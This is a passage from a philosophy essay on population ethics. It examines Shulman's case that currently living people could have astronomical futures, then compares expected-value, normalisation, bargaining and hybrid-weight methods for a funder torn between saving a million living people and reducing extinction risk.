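Some philosophers think the right account of identity avoids this problem. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) rejects Jacob Ross's claim that fission must upset everyday ethics even if nobody ceases to exist when a person divides. A person-affecting theorist who adopted such an account would still have to say how much a second successor adds to the reasons for splitting.

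### Existing people with astronomical futures

In 2019 Carl Shulman argued that the far future could dominate our decisions even if only necessary people counted. On this view, contingent people don't count at all, whether their lives would be good or bad. Most writers assume the distant future would then hardly matter, because nobody who exists now will be there. Shulman described three ways that assumption could be wrong.

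The first is life extension, which Bostrom had already discussed in *Astronomical Waste*. He thought technological forecasts were so unreliable that it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will share in a space-faring future below about 1%. Suppose each of us has a 1% chance of living for a billion years. Each of us would then have ten million expected years from that chance alone, compared with the 40 or so years that people now have left on average. On a hard view, each of us should then give up something worth a year of life to reduce the risk of extinction by just one in ten million. With only 40 years at stake, the reduction would have to be more than one in forty.

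Second, existing people could be copied. If the copies count as continuations of the originals, a few billion people could give rise to an unlimited population of necessary people, and all the usual arguments about the size of the future would apply again.

The third involves aliens. Nothing we do can affect a distant civilisation before light from here reaches it, so everyone alive there at that moment is a necessary person, someone who exists whatever we choose. If those aliens live long enough, our descendants could reach them and help or harm them. Humanity's survival would then matter for the aliens' sake, even if our descendants counted for nothing.

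The argument from life extension needs extremely long lives. A 1% chance of Bostrom's 1,400 years is worth only 14 expected years, which is less than the 40 we have left. The argument also assumes that the billionth year is worth as much as the fortieth. If no life could be worth more than a hundred times our remaining 40 years, a 1% chance of the best possible life would only double what we have to lose. And after a billion years, a person might have so little in common with her present self that her welfare then would give her little reason to make sacrifices now.

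A company that needed a trillion workers would probably copy a few suitable people, not everyone. If their successors counted in full, a view on which only necessary people matter could imply that we should arrange the whole future around a handful of volunteers. And if the company built its template as Bradley and Saad's developers build Emma, by blending scans of thousands of brains, the trillion workers might not continue anyone in particular, in which case they would not count at all. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on how an engineer made the template. St Jules's diminishing weights would remove most of this problem, but also most of the force of Shulman's second route.

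As for aliens, we don't know whether any exist, whether they live long enough or whether our arrival would be good for them.

Shulman needs only a small chance that one of these possibilities is real, because the numbers are so large. People can resist his argument if they refuse to let tiny chances of enormous benefits decide what we should do, but they can resist the total view's demands in the same way. People who do go by expected welfare can't assume that they can ignore the far future by counting only necessary people.

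The far future could still matter a great deal without a duty to create happy people, but the priorities would be different. On the total view, a delay of a few decades matters very little if it makes a good future more likely. But if the far future matters because people now alive might enjoy it, they have to survive until the technology arrives, and roughly 60 million of them die with each year of delay.

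## Dividing a budget when unsure whether the asymmetry is true

None of these cases settles whether the asymmetry is true, so a funder who has to spend her budget this year must decide while unsure. Suppose she can either save a million people who are alive now or cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If humanity survives, another 10¹⁶ people will live, all with good lives.

- On the total view, cutting the risk is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ expected lives, which is 10,000 times as much as saving a million people.
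- On a hard view, those future lives can't justify letting existing people die. Cutting the risk counts only because it saves 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation, so she ought to save the million.
- On a soft view, she may do either.

We have to assume that saving a million people has no lasting effect on population size. If it made every later generation larger by one part in 8,000, as Alexandrie and Eden's argument suggests it might, it would add more than 10¹² future lives. The total view would then favour saving the million too, and the funder's uncertainty wouldn't affect the decision.

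### Maximising expected moral value

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) examine the proposal that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each view, we take the value it gives an option, multiply by our credence in the view, and add up the results. If the funder has a credence of p in the total view and otherwise accepts a hard view, and we measure both in lives, the two options are equal when

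p × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10⁶,

so p is about 1 in 10,000. (The 8,000 living people lower it by less than 1%.) If her credence in the total view is 10%, cutting the risk comes out about a thousand times better, even though she is 90% sure that it is the wrong choice.

Greaves and Ord say that the total view "overpowers" its rivals in such cases. As the possible future population grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while the most the funder can lose on a view that counts only the living stays at a million lives. So if the funder has any credence in the total view, it will decide the matter when the possible population is large enough. They show that it also overpowers the average view, and views on which each extra life adds less value than the one before.

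Their own, more cautious example assumes that humanity lasts another million years, with seven billion people per century, and that the present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. The net gain on the total view is then 99 times the loss on a view that counts only the living, so the break-even credence in the total view is about 1%. For a project to settle 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million to one.

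The argument doesn't cover every version of the asymmetry. Greaves and Ord consider only views that rank all outcomes and put numbers on the differences, so they set aside views on which some outcomes can't be compared. That excludes Broome's neutral range. It also excludes the asymmetry as Thomas states it, because his version is a claim about what we ought to choose.

Soft views are especially hard to include in the sum. On Thomas's formulas, the soft theorist's reasons in this choice have zero strength in either direction. If we enter that as a tie, the soft view has no influence on the sum. A funder with 99.9% credence in the soft view and 0.1% in the total view would then have to reduce the extinction risk, even though she is almost certain that either choice is permitted. A defender of the soft view can object that a tie misrepresents it, because two options can both be permitted without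 being equally good, but she then has to say what we should enter instead.

### Whether the views share a unit

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on counting a living person's life as equally valuable on both views. Some philosophers, including Broome, deny that we can compare values across theories. Multiplying every value in a theory by a million leaves its verdicts the same but makes it dominate any sum that includes other theories.

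Greaves and Ord have a reasonable answer for this pair of views. A supporter of the total view and someone who counts only the living can agree on how good it is to save an existing person and disagree only about whether anybody else counts, so the value of saving an existing person is a natural unit for comparing their views. It is less natural if the funder's hard view rests on complaints or rights, because she may then think that abandoning a living person is much worse than the loss of one life's welfare. If a life saved matters 100 times as much on her hard view as on the total view, the break-even credence rises to about 1%. If it matters 10,000 times as much, it rises to about 50%.

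Greaves and Ord also mention the possibility that each of us may choose our own exchange rate, within reason, much as some philosophers think we may choose our own credences. If so, the break-even credence depends as much on the funder's choice as on the two views.

### When the largest numbers decide

Even if there is a common unit, many people find it fanatical to let a view they think is almost certainly false determine what they do. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who thinks this theory is very unlikely to be true might still have to organise her life around it.

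Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with this objection, and agree that a minute credence in the goodness of setting cats on fire shouldn't rule anyone's decisions. But they compare the total view to the risk of a house fire, which we insure against even though the chance of one is well under 1%. Given the state of the debate, they doubt that an honest enquirer could have a credence in the total view of less than about 1%.

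The comparison with insurance is weaker for our funder, because her two uncertainties multiply. If she has a credence of 1% in the total view, the chance that it is true and that her money will prevent extinction is only one in 100 million. The moral uncertainty is more worrying than the factual one, because it doesn't average out across funders. If thousands of funders each cut the risk by one in a million, together they make a real difference to humanity's prospects, but if the total view is false, it is false for all of them.

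Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, accepts the method but argues that the total view has a rival. Greaves and Ord had noted that a view could avoid being overpowered if its opposition to preventing extinction also grew without limit as the future got larger, but they doubted that any plausible view was like this. Rozendal points out that views that give misery more weight than happiness can meet this condition. If misery counts ten times as much, a future with less than ten times as much happiness as misery is bad overall, and worse the larger it is. The total view counts the same future as good if it contains more happiness than misery. Rozendal calls the range where happiness is between one and ten times misery the "disagreement zone".

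We can add this to the funder's problem by dropping the assumption that all future lives are good. Suppose instead that there are two good lives for every bad one, and that the bad lives are as bad as the good ones are good. Cutting the risk of extinction then adds about 6.7 billion good lives and 3.3 billion bad ones, in expectation. The table shows the net result, measured in good lives, and how much credence she would need in the total view if the rest of her credence were in the rival view.

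| Rival view | Value on the total view | Value on the rival view | Break-even credence in the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness counts a tenth as much | +3.3 billion | −2.7 billion | 44% |
| Misery counts ten times as much | +3.3 billion | −26.7 billion | 89% |
| Only misery counts | +3.3 billion | −3.3 billion | 50% |

The first two rows have the same ratio between happiness and misery. They differ only in whether we hold happiness or misery fixed when we compare the view with the total view. Rozendal finds no clear reason to prefer either choice, so the lack of a common unit matters a great deal.

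If only one future life in a hundred were bad, a view that counted only misery would weigh less heavily against the future, and the break-even credence would be about 1%. That is still a hundred times as high as when the rival view counts only the living. Rozendal sets aside views that give happiness no weight, because they favour extinction whatever the future is like. Versions of the asymmetry that let good lives offset bad ones wouldn't weigh against the future in any of these examples.

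This is an effective reply to the claim that the total view always wins, but it does little for the million people alive today. Their lives barely affect the result in any row of the table, so whether the funder saves them depends almost entirely on how much misery she expects in the distant future.

### Giving each view an equal say

Instead of looking for a common unit, we can rescale the views so that each has the same spread of values across some set of options, then maximise expected value as before. We can measure the spread by the range from best to worst or by the variance, which also takes account of the options in between. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) devote a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* to the variance method.

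The result depends heavily on which options we include. If we include only the funder's two, each view treats the difference between them as its whole range, so the view with more credence wins and the break-even point is 50%. Now suppose we include everything from certain extinction to certain survival:

1. On the total view, that range is 10¹⁶ lives. The funder's choice concerns about 10¹⁰ of them, or a millionth of the range.
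2. On the hard view, the range is the eight billion people now alive. Her choice concerns 992,000 of them, or about one part in 8,000.
3. So the choice is about 124 times as important on the hard view, relative to everything else, and she should save the million unless her credence in the total view is above 99%.

We have moved the break-even credence from 50% to 99% without changing the funder's choice or the content of either view. Using variance instead of range doesn't solve this problem, and Rozendal adds that calculating the variance would also require knowing how likely each possible future is. Greaves and Ord concede that methods of this kind make it much harder for the total view to overpower its rivals.

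### Bargaining between views

Newberry and Ord compare a morally uncertain person to a parliament. They credit the idea to Bostrom, who has suggested that the interests of existing people could be one voice in such a parliament. Each view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which prevents a bare majority from getting its way every time. If our funder has 10% credence in the total view and the delegates reach no deal, there is a 10% chance that her whole budget goes towards cutting extinction risk.

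Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use John Nash's theory of bargaining instead of a vote. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if the negotiations fail. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the sides' gains over their fallbacks, after we raise each gain to the power of our credence in that view. Suppose the funder gives a share x of her budget to cutting the risk, each further dollar does as much good as the last, and each side's fallback is the worst result available to it:

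1. On the total view, the gain is x × (10¹⁰ − 10⁶) lives.
2. On the hard view, the gain is (1 − x) × 992,000 lives.
3. The large numbers multiply the product by the same amount whatever x is, so we can ignore them and maximise xᵖ × (1 − x)¹⁻ᵖ.
4. This is largest when x = p.

The share for the future therefore equals her credence in the total view, whether 10¹⁶ or 10²⁴ lives are at stake. We also don't need a common unit, because changing the units of either view only changes the numbers we ignored in step 3.

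In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend the same division on different grounds. They imagine that each moral view has a representative, who starts with a share of the budget proportional to our credence in that view and accepts a deal only if it is better than spending the share alone. In one case, a donor is torn between total utilitarianism and the view that creating people is wrong. If she split her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects would cancel out. Both representatives would rather spend all of it on bed nets against malaria, so she should do that.

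Our funder might find a similar compromise, such as a pandemic programme that would save some 700,000 living people and cut the risk of extinction by 0.7 in a million, doing about 70% as much good as the best option on each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's calculation for an example with this structure implies that she should put her whole budget into the programme if her credence in the total view is between 30% and 70%. If she maximised expected value in lives, she would still choose the option that cuts extinction risk most, since the programme would do only 70% as much for the future.

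Kaczmarek and colleagues also have a better way of treating soft views. The representative of a soft view doesn't mind how its share of the money is spent, so either use is acceptable. A funder with 40% credence in the total view, 30% in a soft view and 30% in a hard view may therefore give the future anything from 40% to 70% of her budget. Her credence in the soft view gives her some freedom, which it didn't under expected value.

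The main drawback of bargaining is that the result can stay the same when something that clearly matters changes. If the first option saved only 10,000 living people instead of a million, it would still get the same share of the budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that their version rates dividing the money and tossing a weighted coin for all of it as equally good, though people who want to divide it would probably not be content with the coin. They add that the result depends on which decisions we consider together. If the funder will later face another decision that matters far more on the hard view than on the total view, the delegates could trade, and all of this budget might go to the future in return for a later concession.

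Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one form of the expected-value method in 2019. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the version of their paper published in 2024 found neither approach clearly better. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest considering together all the choices a person can make now. That is sensible, but it could mean a funder who plans ten years ahead should spend this year's budget differently from one who plans year by year.

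### Acting on the most credible view

A funder could also follow the view she thinks most likely, but which view that is depends on how she counts them. Suppose she has 40% credence in the total view and 15% in each of Thomas's four versions of the asymmetry. She would follow the total view if she counted each version separately, even though she is 60% sure that the asymmetry is true. If she counted the asymmetry as one view, she would follow it instead, but its hard and soft versions differ on what she may do.

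Newberry and Ord discuss a variant in which we choose the option most likely to be permissible. With these credences, there is a 70% chance that cutting the extinction risk is permissible, because the total view and both soft versions allow it, and a 60% chance that saving the million is permissible. The variant solves the problem of counting views, but the number of lives at stake makes no difference to either method.

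The next table shows how much of the budget goes towards cutting the extinction risk under each method. The funder is unsure only between the total view and a hard view, has no compromise available, and faces no diminishing returns.

| Method | 10% credence in the total view | 60% credence in the total view |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, measured in lives | 100% | 100% |
| Equal spread across her two options | 0% | 100% |
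| Equal spread from extinction to survival | 0% | 0% |
| Bargaining | 10% | 60% |
| Most credible view | 0% | 100% |

The funder is therefore still uncertain, but now about which method to use. Of the methods here, only bargaining divides the budget. The expected-value methods could also divide it if returns diminished, but with a credence of 10%, a funder who counted in lives would keep paying to cut the extinction risk until the last dollar reduced it by only a thousandth as much as the first.

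### Giving contingent lives a reduced weight

Someone might hold a single intermediate view rather than be torn between two. McMahan, for example, believes that our reasons to create good lives are real but weaker than our reasons to benefit people who exist anyway. Chappell defends a hybrid of this kind and calls the weaker reasons impersonal. He argues that if you see a child drowning, resolving to have another child is not an adequate substitute for a rescue. But he also finds it disturbing to suppose that it would be acceptable to sterilise everyone and use up the planet's resources just because it would make us happier.

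Chappell denies that this creates a duty to have children. Other people's need for kidneys doesn't oblige us to donate one, and he thinks our right to decide what happens to our bodies protects us even more strongly from having to bear a child. His view keeps the most familiar part of the asymmetry but rejects the usual explanation for it. This argument doesn't apply to the funder, though, because she is giving money rather than the use of her body.

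Let w be the weight of a contingent life compared with the life of someone who exists anyway. Saving the million comes first if

w × 10¹⁰ + 8,000 < 1,000,000,

which means that w must be below about 1 in 10,000. This is the same number as the break-even credence, but it means something different. A funder with a low credence in the total view thinks that future lives probably don't matter in this way and might matter fully. A funder who accepts the hybrid is sure that they matter a little. She can't complain that a view she rejects is controlling her decision, and she has no second view to bargain with.

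The required weight also changes with the size of the future:

| Future lives at stake | Expected lives from cutting the risk by one in a million | Weight below which the living come first |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | about 1 in 100 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | about 1 in a trillion |

Chappell doesn't propose a number, and he expects the weaker reasons to add up to a strong case for preventing extinction. To resist that conclusion, a funder needs a reason for choosing a very small weight. She might start from ordinary judgments, since many of us would rescue the drowning child even if the alternative were to create ten happy people, or perhaps a thousand. But these judgments are unstable. If we could either double one person's happiness or create a second person who was just as happy, it isn't obvious that we should choose the first. And hardly anyone's intuitions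 are precise enough to distinguish a weight of 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 20,000, although the funder's decision depends on which is right.

A bigger problem is that she can't keep adjusting the weight to get the answer she wants. If she learns that the future could contain 10²⁴ people instead of 10¹⁶, she has learned nothing about how much each of them matters, but she would have to divide the weight by 100 million to keep putting the living first. If the weight were one in a trillion, she would have to save one stranger rather than create 500 billion people with wonderful lives, even if nobody else were affected. Anyone who believes that has little reason to call the view a hybrid. Being unsure of the weight doesn't help much either. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is zero and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the average is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high for the million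 to come first.

She could instead put a ceiling on the combined value of all contingent good lives, so that each one adds less than the last. In her case, the living would come first if the ceiling were below about 992 billion lives, or 124 times the present population. One advantage of a ceiling is that it doesn't need adjusting whenever estimates of the future get larger. But we would still need a reason to put it there rather than ten times higher, and a defender of the asymmetry won't want a similar ceiling on the badness of miserable lives. If only the good lives have a ceiling and a fixed share of people are miserable, even one in a billion, the bad lives will eventually outweigh the good ones as the population grows.
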